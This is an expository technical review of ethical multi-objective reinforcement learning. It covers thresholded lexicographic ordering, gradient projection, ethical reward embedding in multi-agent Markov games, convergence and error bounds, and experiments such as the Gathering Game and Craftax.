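Some designers want gains in a higher-ranked objective to stop counting past a limit. Thresholded lexicographic ordering does this by giving each objective except the last a threshold and ignoring any gain above it. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver whose employer refunds tolls up to a fixed budget. The driver wants to stay within the budget but gains nothing by spending less.

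Suppose the budget is 10 and the driver travels from city A through B to C. From A to B, the coast road has a toll of 8 and an enjoyment of 10, and the inland road has a toll of 2 and no enjoyment. From B to C, the mountain road has a toll of 7 and an enjoyment of 6, and the valley road has a toll of 1 and no enjoyment.

| Route | Total toll | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, mountain | 15 | 16 |
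| Coast, valley | 9 | 10 |
| Inland, mountain | 9 | 6 |
| Inland, valley | 3 | 0 |

The best route within the budget is the coast road followed by the valley road. But for a driver who starts in B with a budget of 10, the mountain road is best. The best road from B therefore depends on what the driver has already spent, whereas the Bellman equation requires the best continuation from B to be the same however the driver got there.

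Thresholded Q-learning can go wrong here if the toll table records the lowest total toll still possible. In A, the coast road looks acceptable because the driver could take the valley road afterwards. In B, the mountain road also looks acceptable because its toll of 7 is below the limit of 10. The driver takes both and spends 15.

Tercan and Prabhu say that the algorithm of Gábor and colleagues clips each value at the threshold during learning. Both roads from B then have a clipped value of −10, so the coast road is worth −8 − 10 = −18 in A and the inland road is worth −12. The driver takes the inland road and then the mountain road. This route stays within the budget but gives an enjoyment of 6 instead of 10.

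A strict ranking doesn't have this problem. If the driver always wants the lowest toll, the valley road is best from B however much the driver has already spent. The two papers therefore don't conflict, because Tercan and Prabhu argue that the Bellman equation doesn't apply with thresholds, while Skalse and colleagues prove convergence for strict rankings. Their two accounts of the 1998 algorithm are also compatible, because thresholds too high to reach never clip any values, which leaves a strict ranking with zero tolerance.

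One solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. Tercan and Prabhu write a single reward that equals the driver's enjoyment if the trip stays within the budget and a penalty proportional to the overspending if it doesn't. They prove that this reward orders individual trips correctly, but it doesn't always order averages correctly when tolls are uncertain, because enough enjoyment on most trips can outweigh occasional overspending. The reward can also hinder learning. Until the agent has learned to stay within the budget, every completed trip brings a penalty, so the agent may learn to avoid arriving.

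### Agents that never arrive

Tercan and Prabhu also found failures in a simpler setting, where the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower one is to avoid bad tiles. In their small maze, the direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour that avoids it takes four. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay.

A designer who wants the agent to take the detour has to allow some slack on the top objective. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³ = 0.729, so the slack must be at least 0.171. On the last tile before the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 1, while bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9. Ruling out the bump requires a slack below 0.1, so no slack meets both requirements. With a slack of 0.171, the agent can bump into the wall at every step, because each delay is within the slack and makes no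 difference to the tile objective. Tercan and Prabhu show that a suitable slack exists only for discount factors below about 0.62, while designers usually choose values close to 1.

In a longer maze, some rows of tiles carry a penalty of 5 and others a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A designer who wants the agent to avoid only the 5-penalty rows can't do this with a single slack, because discounting makes a two-step delay lower the return more near the goal. Any slack that allows a detour around the last 5-penalty row also allows the earlier detours, including those around 4-penalty rows.

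In one attempt to repair the method, Tercan and Prabhu updated the table for the top objective using the action the agent would actually take next. The values were then no longer based on a direct path that the agent wouldn't follow, but the update could produce an endless cycle. Once an action's value rose above the threshold, the agent used it to delay. The delays lowered the value below the threshold, so the agent stopped delaying and the value rose again.

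### Projecting one objective's gradient

Their alternative, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, adjusts the policy directly and needs no table of values. It works on the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. Before each step, it changes the step's direction so that improving this objective doesn't harm those ranked above it.

The simplest method takes the direction that most improves the lower objective and removes the part that goes against the higher one. Suppose the higher objective is −x² − y² and the current point is (−0.5, 0), where its value is −0.25. The higher objective improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the lower one in the direction (−1, 1). Removing the conflicting part leaves (0, 1), which is at a right angle to (1, 0). Moving at a right angle leaves the higher objective unharmed only if the step is infinitely small, and a step of 0.1 to (−0.5,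 0.1) lowers it to −0.26.

Tercan and Prabhu therefore require an angle smaller than 90° by a margin Δ. With a margin of 10°, the direction becomes about (0.14, 0.80). A step of 0.1 times this direction leads to about (−0.486, 0.080), where the higher objective has risen slightly to −0.243.

They prove that if all objectives are concave (shaped like a single hill) and smooth, and the steps are small enough, each step improves the current objective without lowering the ones above it, until no sufficiently safe direction is left. The algorithm may stop there even if a better policy exists. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where expected reward is generally not a concave function of the policy's parameters and the agent has to estimate the directions from experience.

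The learning version also uses the rewards of a single episode to check whether an objective has reached its threshold. If a robot steals on one trip in five, it appears to have met its ethical threshold on the other four, so the algorithm switches to the individual objective.

In the maze where the top objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of the projection method's 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Where the top objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. Tercan and Prabhu say thresholded Q-learning fails completely in both settings, so the projection method does better, but its runs still often fail in a maze with very few states. In a third test, the agent had to find the right fruit in a tree with five levels of branches and six objectives. The projection method succeeded with a suitable margin, whereas thresholded Q-learning and the right-angle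 projection both failed.

### Is a ranking different from a constraint?

Lexicographic optimisation agrees with maximising one reward under a constraint on another when the constraint's limit equals the best attainable value of the top objective, which a designer can find by solving that objective first. In the shop with two unreliable tills, this value is −0.5. A ranking is therefore equivalent to the series of constrained problems that Miura and colleagues solve, with the slack set to 0, and the policy-gradient algorithm of Skalse and colleagues in effect solves that series all at once. Skalse and colleagues call lexicographic and constrained optimisation "qualitatively different" and write that they generally lead to different policies, which is right if the designer fixes the limit in advance.

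Tercan and Prabhu describe a similar reduction for thresholds. The designer adds one threshold at a time, in order of importance, until no policy can meet them all. With seven thresholds this can take seven tests, or three with binary search. In practice it is hard to tell whether a set of thresholds is impossible to meet or the agent needs more training.

The equivalence requires the exact optimum, but learning provides only an estimate. If the designer estimates the best ethical value in the shop at −0.49, no policy meets the constraint. If the estimate is −0.55, the best permitted policy has the robot deliberately steal on about one trip in 190, because the constraint allows a shortfall of 0.05 ethical points and theft earns more than paying. By contrast, the action-value filter with a tolerance of 0.05 and accurate estimates removes theft completely, because theft is 9.5 ethical points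 worse than paying at either till.

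## Several agents learning at once

The guarantees so far apply to one learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Pedestrians and other customers can be part of such an environment as long as their behaviour follows fixed probabilities. When several agents learn at once, each changes the environment for the others.

The standard model is the Markov game. It has states like an MDP, but every agent chooses an action at each step, the next state depends on all the actions, and each agent receives its own reward. If all agents but one keep to fixed policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, and its best policy in that MDP is a best response to the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. An agent's policy is dominant if it is a best response to the other agents whatever policies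 they follow.

### A weight that depends on the neighbours

Suppose two shopping robots are in the same shop, where the queue is always long. Theft saves a robot 20 points if the other robot pays. If the other robot steals, the cashier leaves the till to chase it and the queue doubles, so theft then saves the first robot 40 points. The penalty for theft is 10 points multiplied by the ethical weight w.

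| The other robot | Points saved by theft | Net gain at w = 3 | Net gain at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| Steals | 40 | 10 | −10 |

A designer who studies one robot while the other pays finds a threshold of 2 and might choose a weight of 3. At that weight, both robots paying is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both stealing. Paying is dominant only at weights above 4.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) notes that the trade-offs open to one agent depend on the policies of the others. The paper reduces the search for Pareto-Nash equilibria to solving ordinary Markov games. In such an equilibrium, no agent can improve on one objective by changing only its own policy without losing on another. This definition doesn't rank the objectives. In the shop, theft always gains individual reward and loses ethical reward, so every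 combination of paying and stealing is an equilibrium.

### The 2023 theorem

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the ethical embedding to Markov games. In an ethical multi-objective Markov game, each agent has an individual, a normative and an evaluative reward. The individual reward can depend on every agent's actions, but the other two, which are ethical, depend only on the state and the agent's own action. The same action earns the same ethical reward whichever agent performs it, and all agents have the same ethical weight.

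An agent's policy is ethical with respect to the other agents' policies if it achieves the highest normative and evaluative values possible while the others keep their policies fixed. It is best-ethical if it also earns the most individual reward among such policies. The agents are in a best-ethical equilibrium when every agent's policy is best-ethical with respect to the others' policies.

The theorem requires a stronger condition, which the paper calls best-ethical dominance. Whatever the other agents do, an agent's policy must score at least as well as any alternative on both ethical rewards. It must also earn at least as much individual reward as any alternative that is ethical with respect to the others' policies. If every agent has such a policy, some finite weight makes these policies a dominant equilibrium for the combined reward.

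The published proof skips a step. It shows that, at a large enough weight, every dominant policy is ethically dominant, then concludes that a best-ethically-dominant policy is dominant. This doesn't follow, because there might be no dominant policy. The ratio argument from the single-agent theorem supplies the missing step for deterministic policies, the only kind the proof covers, because there are finitely many combinations of an agent's alternatives and the others' policies. Where the ethical shortfall is 0, the alternative gains nothing, by the definition of best-ethical dominance.

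The theorem therefore guarantees that some weight exists at which a particular ethical equilibrium is dominant. Other equilibria may also exist, since an agent may have alternatives that do equally well. The equilibrium is unique if each agent's policy is strictly better than every alternative, whatever the other agents do.

The paper also does not prove that learning agents converge to the equilibrium. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, but for each agent these change as the others learn. A dominant policy makes learning easier because an agent's best policy stays the same as the others learn, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that the agent can learn it without considering them. This is plausible, but they go further and write that the agents are guaranteed to learn an ethical equilibrium.

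### Finding one weight for everyone

The embedding process splits the game into single-agent problems, in four steps:

1. Choose any policies for the agents, such as standing still.
2. For each agent, hold the others to those policies and compute its best-ethical policy with an algorithm that ranks ethics first.
3. For each agent, hold the others to the ethical policies just found and compute its ethical weight with the single-agent method.
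4. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

The second step relies on strict dominance, which makes an agent's best-ethical policy the same whatever the others do. The third step needs a further assumption, because it computes the weight only for when everyone else already behaves ethically. In the shop, this gives a threshold of 2, although paying is dominant only when the weight is above 4.

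Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explicitly assume that any weight that makes the ethical policies a Nash equilibrium also makes them dominant. They are considering situations where a few agents can do all the good required, as when one passer-by can save a child from a pond. They argue that an agent then needs the strongest incentive when the others already behave well. With theft in the shop, however, the robot needs the strongest incentive when the other robot behaves badly.

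The theorem still guarantees that a weight exists when this assumption fails, but the process may not find it. Checking every combination of the other agents' policies is impractical, but in the shop the designer could instead use a bound on the gain from theft.

### When both agents have to act

A larger weight can't solve every problem of this kind. Suppose a fallen shelf blocks an aisle, and lifting it takes two robots. A robot that helps loses 1 point, and it gains w points only if the other robot helps too. The table gives one robot's total.

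| | The other helps | The other does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Help | w − 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the weight w is above 1, both robots helping is an equilibrium. But both doing nothing is an equilibrium at every weight, because a robot that helps alone loses 1 point and doesn't receive w.

A robot gains on average by helping if the chance that the other helps is above 1/w, so a larger weight lowers this threshold. When w is 10, the threshold is one in ten. If an idle robot picks one of the two actions at random on a tenth of its steps during training, it helps on one step in twenty, so a weight above 20 makes helping worthwhile for the other. Once exploration stops, however, two idle robots have no reason to start helping, whatever the weight.

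The example falls outside the 2023 definition because the ethical reward depends on both robots' actions. A designer could fix that by adding a state in which both robots are holding the shelf and rewarding each robot for lifting it there. But the theorem still wouldn't apply, because neither taking hold of the shelf nor doing nothing would be best-ethically dominant. With an idle partner, a robot's ethical value is 0 either way, so both choices are ethical, and doing nothing earns more individual reward. With a helpful partner, only helping is ethical.

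Mutual inaction is even a best-ethical equilibrium, because each robot does as well ethically as it can while the other does nothing. Agents that rank ethics strictly first could therefore also get stuck in mutual inaction.

A designer could instead reward each robot for trying to help, whatever the other does. Helping is then worth w − 1 in both columns, so any weight above 1 makes it dominant, but a robot could also earn this reward by tugging at the shelf alone. If one owner controls both robots, the designer could also treat them as a single agent that chooses both actions. The single-agent theorem then applies, and any weight above 1 makes the pair lift the shelf.

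### The Ethical Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their process on two agents that collect apples on a 3 × 4 grid. Apples grow back in three cells, each with a 5% chance per step when it is empty and unoccupied. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, but Agent 2 is more efficient and gets the apple whenever both step into the same cell. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out.

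An agent gains 1 point for each apple it gathers, loses 1 for each apple it donates, and loses 1 for every step on which it has fewer than 10 apples. The normative reward is −1 when an agent takes from the donation box while it has 10 or more apples. The evaluative reward is 0.7 when an agent donates while it has more than 10 apples and the box has room.

The immediate effect of a donation is therefore 0.7w − 1, which is positive if w is above about 1.43. With a five-apple box, the computed weights were 1.6 for Agent 2 and 2.6 for Agent 1, so both agents received 2.6. The weights are higher than 1.43 probably because donating also takes a step the agent could spend gathering.

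Each agent learned separately using Q-learning, over 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, with a discount factor of 0.8. The table gives averages over 50 simulations of the learned policies, each lasting 400 steps. The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 when all agents have the same number of apples to 1 when one agent has all the apples.

| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Both survive | Gini ratio |
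|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% | 0.08 |

The total, including apples left in the box, was between 41 and 44 in every row, so the ethical rewards changed how the agents shared the apples but hardly affected how many they gathered. Agent 2 typically got 10 apples for itself and then donated, and Agent 1 took from the box until it had enough.

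For comparison, the group trained agents that kept the two objectives separate and ranked ethics first. Both agents again survived, but Agent 2 ended with about 5 fewer apples than under the combined reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to using a single-agent algorithm, which isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in a game, although their own Q-learners were also single-agent algorithms.

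The theorem probably doesn't cover this experiment. The paper argues informally that each agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy and illustrates this with a state in which no apples are nearby. But suppose both agents stand on the square that borders two apple cells, and both cells hold an apple. Agent 1 has exactly 10 apples and the box has room, so one more apple would let it make a praiseworthy donation. Agent 2 wins any contest for an apple, so Agent 1 should go to whichever cell Agent 2 doesn't choose. No single move is best against every policy of Agent 2, so Agent 1 has no dominant policy.

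The results are still encouraging, since they suggest that the method can work when its conditions aren't met. But a designer can't easily tell when to rely on it, because testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is an open problem, according to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

### Five agents and a trial-and-error weight

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use their approximate embedding to extend the experiment to five agents that see only part of the environment, in a version of the game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of attempts to pick an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. Every agent needs 40 apples to survive a 500-step season.

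The reference policy came from a multi-agent version of LPPO. The group searched for a weight between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the interval, and accepted a weight if the trained agents' total ethical return was within 4 points of the reference policy's. Each search took six training runs, averaging about 70 million steps.

| Efficient agents | Weight found | All survive at that weight | All survive with individual reward only |
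|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 98% | 66% |

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that a large enough weight exists. They require only one of the finished environment's Nash equilibria to be best-ethical, which is a weaker condition than the 2023 paper's. In the fallen-shelf example, their search for a weight could fail in two ways. If the reference robots help but the trained ones settle on inaction, the search keeps raising the weight, although the weight isn't the problem. If the reference robots do nothing, the search accepts even a weight near 0.

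Adding up the agents' returns can also hide a loss to one of them. In the environment with four efficient agents, the total ethical return of the final policies was within 0.2 points of the reference. But the inefficient agent's individual return fell from −7.93 to −18.10, because the efficient agents gathered more apples and left fewer for it.

### Whose ethics the agents share

The equal-treatment rule assumes that the agents, or the people they serve, agree on what is ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify it by defining moral values as ideals that members of a culture share. But robots from different firms or countries may meet in the same street, and even members of one culture disagree. In the Gathering Game, 10 apples count as enough for everyone. An agent with a family to feed might reasonably need 20, but it would be penalised for taking an eleventh from the box.

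People who share the same values may also rank them differently, so one group's ethical policy can be unethical by another's ranking.

The theorem treats each agent separately, so it would also hold if each agent had its own ethical reward and a best-ethically-dominant policy for it. But the agents could then follow their own ethical codes perfectly and still work against each other. Suppose one robot earns ethical reward for taking a lost wallet to the till, and another earns it for putting the wallet back where the owner dropped it. The robots could keep moving the wallet back and forth, both earning ethical reward.

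## From optimal policies to learned ones

The optimality guarantee applies to the optimal policy for a designed reward, but a trained agent follows the policy it has when training stops. Dargasz writes that an agent in an ethical environment will behave ethically once its policy is close enough to the optimal one. How close it has to be depends on the ethical weight. If the weight is just above the theorem's threshold, the policy has to be almost exactly optimal.

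### When Q-learning converges

Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries in the agent's table converge to the correct values. The standard result, which includes later extensions, needs the first four conditions listed for lexicographic Q-learning: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, discounting or a task that always ends, and suitable learning rates. It also requires that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time and that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often.

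The learning rates have to shrink, because otherwise every new random outcome keeps moving the estimate. But if they shrink too fast, the agent can't fully correct a bad early estimate.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.8 throughout in the Public Civility Game, and they say that the rate matters little in deterministic environments such as theirs. However, the second agent has a 50% chance of standing still at the start, and the published values suggest that rubbish thrown on the first step may therefore either hit or miss it. With ethical rewards of 10 and −10 and a weight of 0.71, the throw is worth 4.67 if it misses and 4.67 − 7.1 = −2.43 if it hits. The average is 1.12, so the agent should prefer the Ethical policy, which is worth 2.29.

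At a fixed rate of 0.8, the latest throw makes up 80% of the estimate. Even if the estimate has sunk to −2.43, one lucky throw raises it to

$$0.2\times(-2.43)+0.8\times 4.67=3.25$$

This is above 2.29, so the agent prefers to throw and keeps throwing until it hits someone. The estimate then drops to −1.01 or lower, and the agent goes back to using the bin until exploration produces another lucky throw. With rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate would be the average of all the throws and would settle at 1.12 once the later entries were accurate. The published run did end with the Ethical policy, but that doesn't show that the fixed rate is safe, because an agent that seldom tries the throw can look stable for a long time.

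### What neural networks change

Each update to a neural network also shifts its other estimates, including those that the agent uses as targets for learning.

A textbook example shows how value estimates can diverge. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and estimates the value of one state as θ and the value of the next state as 2θ. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0 and θ = 0 would be correct. With a discount factor of 0.9, each update at the first state moves θ towards 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. At a learning rate of 0.1, this multiplies θ by 1.08. If θ starts at 1 and the agent updates only the first state, θ is about 2,200 after 100 updates and keeps growing.

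Practical systems use various techniques to prevent this, but the convergence proof for tables doesn't apply to them. In their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) write that Q-learning with neural networks often fails to converge to an optimum, and that researchers use actor-critic methods to overcome this. Those methods adjust a policy directly, with a second network to estimate values, and are usually guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

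### Breaking norms in order to learn

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that an agent in their environments is free to behave unethically and loses reward when it breaks a norm during learning. An ordinary Q-learner can learn about this penalty only by incurring it.

Suppose the agent in the civility game has six actions on its first step, one of which is to throw the rubbish at the other agent. If it picks an action at random on a tenth of its steps, it will make that throw by chance in one episode in 60. Over 5,000 episodes, it would make about 83 such throws, and about 42 would hit the other agent. With suitable learning rates, its estimate of the value of throwing would typically be off by about 0.4, which is accurate enough to show that throwing is worse than using the bin. Fewer throws would harm the other agent less often but make the estimate less certain.

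A larger ethical weight doesn't prevent these throws, because random exploration doesn't depend on the rewards. If the agent keeps exploring after deployment, it will break norms at the same rate as before, even if its table is perfect.

Designers can avoid the harm by training the agent in a simulation, but the guarantee then applies to the simulation. They can also block forbidden actions, as with the "deontic guard" that *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* proposes as the first stage of an ethical agent, but someone then has to specify which actions to block in each state. An agent that has never been able to steal also has no reason to have learned that stealing is bad, so the guard has to stay on after training. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, similarly object that such shields put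 the safety in the machinery around the agent and not in the agent.

### How much error a weight can absorb

The earlier bound of B/w on the ethical shortfall covers only optimal policies. To extend it, suppose a learned policy π falls short of the best combined return by e:

$$V_0^{\pi}+w\,V_e^{\pi}=V_0^{*}+w\,V_e^{*}-e$$

Let G be the most individual reward that any policy can gain over the ethical-optimal one. Rearranging gives

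$$w\,(V_e^{*}-V_e^{\pi})=V_0^{\pi}-V_0^{*}+e\le G+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{ethical shortfall}\le\frac{G+e}{w}$$

In the civility game, the Unethical policy gains the most, so G = 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08. If e is 0.1, the bound is 5.9 at a weight of 0.71, 0.59 at 7.1, and 0.059 at 71. The first is a weak guarantee, because a policy that never uses the bin has a shortfall of only 2.4. Like B/w, this bound doesn't depend on the threshold.

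If the designer does know the threshold w̄, a better bound is available. By the definition of w̄, no policy gains more individual reward than w̄ times its ethical shortfall. A policy with shortfall D therefore loses at least (w − w̄)D in combined return, which means that

$$\text{ethical shortfall}\le\frac{e}{w-\bar w}$$

The threshold in the civility game is 0.7. The last column of the table gives this bound for an agent within 0.02 of the best combined return.

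| Ethical weight | Ethical policy's return | Regimented policy's return | Margin | Largest ethical shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.294 | 2.27 | 0.024 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.68 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 17.39 | 2.27 | 15.12 | 0.003 |

At the published weight of 0.71, an agent can fall only 0.02 short of the best return, earning 99% of it, and still leave the bin unused five times out of six. At a weight of 1.4, an agent with the same shortfall can leave it unused at most about once in 84 times. The optimal policy is the same at both weights, so the optimality theorem is no basis for preferring one to the other.

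The margin also determines how accurate the agent's table has to be. If every entry is within δ of its true value, the action with the highest entry is at most 2δ worse than the best action. The total discounted loss over all future steps is then at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With the game's discount factor of 0.7, the entries must be within 0.0036 to guarantee a loss below 0.024, but only within about 0.25 for a loss below 1.68.

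These bounds are most useful for choosing a weight before training. Afterwards, it's simpler to run the agent and count its breaches, although this takes many runs if breaches are rare. If a shopping robot makes 300 independent trips without stealing, its owner can be 95% confident that it steals on no more than about 1% of trips. Showing with the same confidence that it steals on no more than one trip in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trips without a theft.

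### What a very large weight does to the task

Even if a larger weight gives more protection, an enormous one would usually make the agent take longer to learn its own task, though the optimal policy would stay the same.

In the shop with two unreliable tills, for example, the quick till earns 2 points more than the slow one. The agent has to detect this difference in a combined reward that also contains a random penalty of 10w on one trip in twenty. After n trips to each till, the random error in the estimated difference is typically

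$$\sqrt{\frac{9.5\,w^2}{n}}$$

To bring this down to 1 point, half the real difference, the agent needs about 9.5w² trips to each till. That is about 86 trips at a weight of 3, but 95,000 at a weight of 100 and 9.5 million at a weight of 1,000.

The noise comes from breaches that the agent can't avoid. A table-based agent that can avoid all penalties doesn't have this problem, but a neural network still may. Designers often rescale rewards so that the largest are around 1. If an ethical penalty is 1,000 times larger than a task reward, the task reward becomes 0.001 after rescaling and hardly affects training. Heavy penalties early in training can also teach a clumsy agent to do nothing.

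A weight of a few times the threshold is a reasonable compromise. In the civility game, raising the weight from 0.71 to 1.4 makes the margin 70 times larger, while doubling it again only triples the margin. Designers can also use an algorithm that keeps the objectives separate, so that the ethical penalties don't obscure the task reward.

### What researchers have tested

Most tests of ethical reinforcement learning use small environments that few other researchers use. Vishwanath and colleagues searched for work published before January 2024, found 605 candidates and kept 48, according to their method section (their introduction says 62). They report that most comparisons were with agents that had no ethical component, so the results don't show which ethical method is better. They describe only two of the simulations as moderately sophisticated, one of smart electricity grids and one of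 financial markets. All the papers they found that use the civility game come from one team.

Tests in large environments are still rare. Besides the five-agent apple-gathering game of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, the main recent example is a study by Singh and colleagues. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures in randomly generated levels. In the first dilemma, the agent loses 10 points of ethical reward for killing a harmless animal, although animals are an easy source of food. The second penalises cutting more than 8 units of wood per episode, and the third penalises killing hostile creatures that are still far away.

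Singh and colleagues trained agents with PPO, using three runs of a billion steps for each setting. One method used a weighted sum. Another used fixed penalties, and some versions of it also ended the episode after one or more violations. A third adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations below a limit. The fourth applied a violation budget to each episode separately and counted the task reward only if the episode stayed within that budget. With a budget of one kill, for example, an episode with a return of 34 scores 34 with no kills, about 33 with one, and about −2 with two.

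The table compares agents with similar average returns in the dilemma about harmless animals, over roughly 2,400 test episodes each.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit of 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
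| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The agent with a budget for each episode killed in more episodes than the agent with an average limit, but it almost never killed twice. The difference was larger in the dilemma about wood, where the agent with a budget had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for an agent with an average limit and a similar return. The dilemma about distant enemies provides little evidence about any method, because even an agent with no ethical reward hardly ever attacked them.

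The first row isn't a fair test of ethical embedding, because its weight is too low. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill gains about 2.5 points of return, but at a weight of 0.1 it loses only 1. By the ratio in the existence proof, the weight would have to be above roughly 0.25 to offset the gain. At the strictest weights, the agents came close to zero violations with returns of 30.9 to 31.0, similar to the strict versions of the other methods. An agent with no ethical reward reached 37.1, so almost complete compliance reduced the return by about 16%.

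This is encouraging for weighted rewards in large environments. But nobody has calculated the optimal policy for Craftax, so we can't say how close these agents are to being ethical-optimal.

Singh and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate ethical agents episode by episode, because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. For a norm that allows no violations, the average number of violations per episode is almost enough to judge an agent, since it can be zero only if every episode is free of violations. An average of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. The distribution of violations across episodes matters more when the designer permits some violations or the agent can't avoid them.

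Craftax is large, but its actions are discrete. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes neural-network methods that approximate the set of policies on the convex hull, including some for continuous actions. A designer could use such a method to estimate the ethical weight, but the estimate may be too low if the approximation misses an important policy. In the civility game, a hull without the Regimented policy would give a threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.7, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.34 would not use the bin. No one appears to have published a test of ethical embedding with continuous actions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) left tests in more complex environments to future work.

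### When the environment changes

The guarantee applies to only one environment, as in the example of the longer December queues. Suppose the individual rewards in the civility game become ten times larger, so that reaching the goal earns 200 points and each step that doesn't reach it loses 10. The required weight rises from 0.7 to 7. At a weight of 1.4, the Unethical policy scores 46.7 − 14 = 32.7, the Regimented policy 22.7 and the Ethical policy 9.3, so an agent that continued to learn would start throwing rubbish at the other agent.

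The ratio of the weight to the threshold shows how much the individual rewards can grow before the guarantee fails. At a weight of 0.71, the guarantee still holds after an increase of 1.4%, and at a weight of 1.4 it holds after any increase short of a doubling. An agent that has stopped learning keeps its old policy when the rewards change. If the change also leads it into states it rarely visited during training, its estimates there may be poor.

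*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, a critique from December 2025, considers this kind of fragility a general weakness of the field. It argues that rule-based methods often struggle when situations are ambiguous or change over time, and that a single reward hides trade-offs. Its alternative comes from virtue ethics, which puts stable character traits first. Researchers would test whether an agent's good conduct lasts when they change its incentives or replace the other agents, but the critique reports no such tests.

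With an embedded reward, a perfect learner would pass a test that changes the incentives as long as the new threshold stayed below the weight. Replacing the other agents can also raise the threshold, as in the shop with two robots.

One of the methods that the critique recommends, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts from a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent loses reward in proportion to the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the template. Suppose the template always pays, theft gains g points, and the agent steals with probability q. If paying and stealing are the only actions, the agent maximises

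$$gq-\lambda q^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{g}{2\lambda}\ \text{ as long as this is at most 1}$$

λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 100 and a gain of 20 points, the agent steals on 10% of its trips, and if the gain doubles, it steals on 20%. A larger λ makes theft rarer but never stops it, because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero, which is also why no weight stopped the robot in the crowded aisle. Under this method the agent steals gradually more often as the gain grows, whereas an agent with an embedded norm obeys it fully until the gain reaches a threshold and not at all beyond that.

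### Errors in the ethical reward

The proofs take the ethical rewards as given, so they can't be used to find mistakes in them. Suppose the civility game were changed so that the agent could take rubbish back out of the bin. The policy that earns the most evaluative reward would be to empty and refill the bin forever. By the group's definition, this would be the only ethical behaviour, and the embedding algorithm would calculate a weight large enough to keep the agent from reaching its goal.

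Smaller errors also limit what a large weight can achieve. Suppose the written ethical reward misstates the true ethical value of every policy by at most η. It might overrate the learned policy by η and underrate the best one by η, so the true shortfall satisfies

$$\text{true ethical shortfall}\le\frac{G+e}{w}+2\eta$$

A larger weight shrinks the first term but not the second. If the reward is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, η can be as large as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The true shortfall can then be 2 points, or two full breaches on the one-point scale, even if training is perfect and the weight is very large.

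### Learning the ethical reward from people

Some researchers try to reduce specification errors by learning rewards from people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn both what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives it. They combine people's comparisons between behaviours with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They test the method in two simulations with discrete states and actions. In one, firefighters respond to an emergency, and the meaning of the values is especially hard to learn. In the other, travellers choose routes on a map inspired by Shanghai's road network, and correlations between the values make each person's weights hard to identify.

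Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. This is a particular problem for strict priorities, since a shopper who always pays in the original shop might have any ethical weight above 2 or might rank honesty above everything else. We can't tell from watching her there what she would do if the queue were ten times as long.

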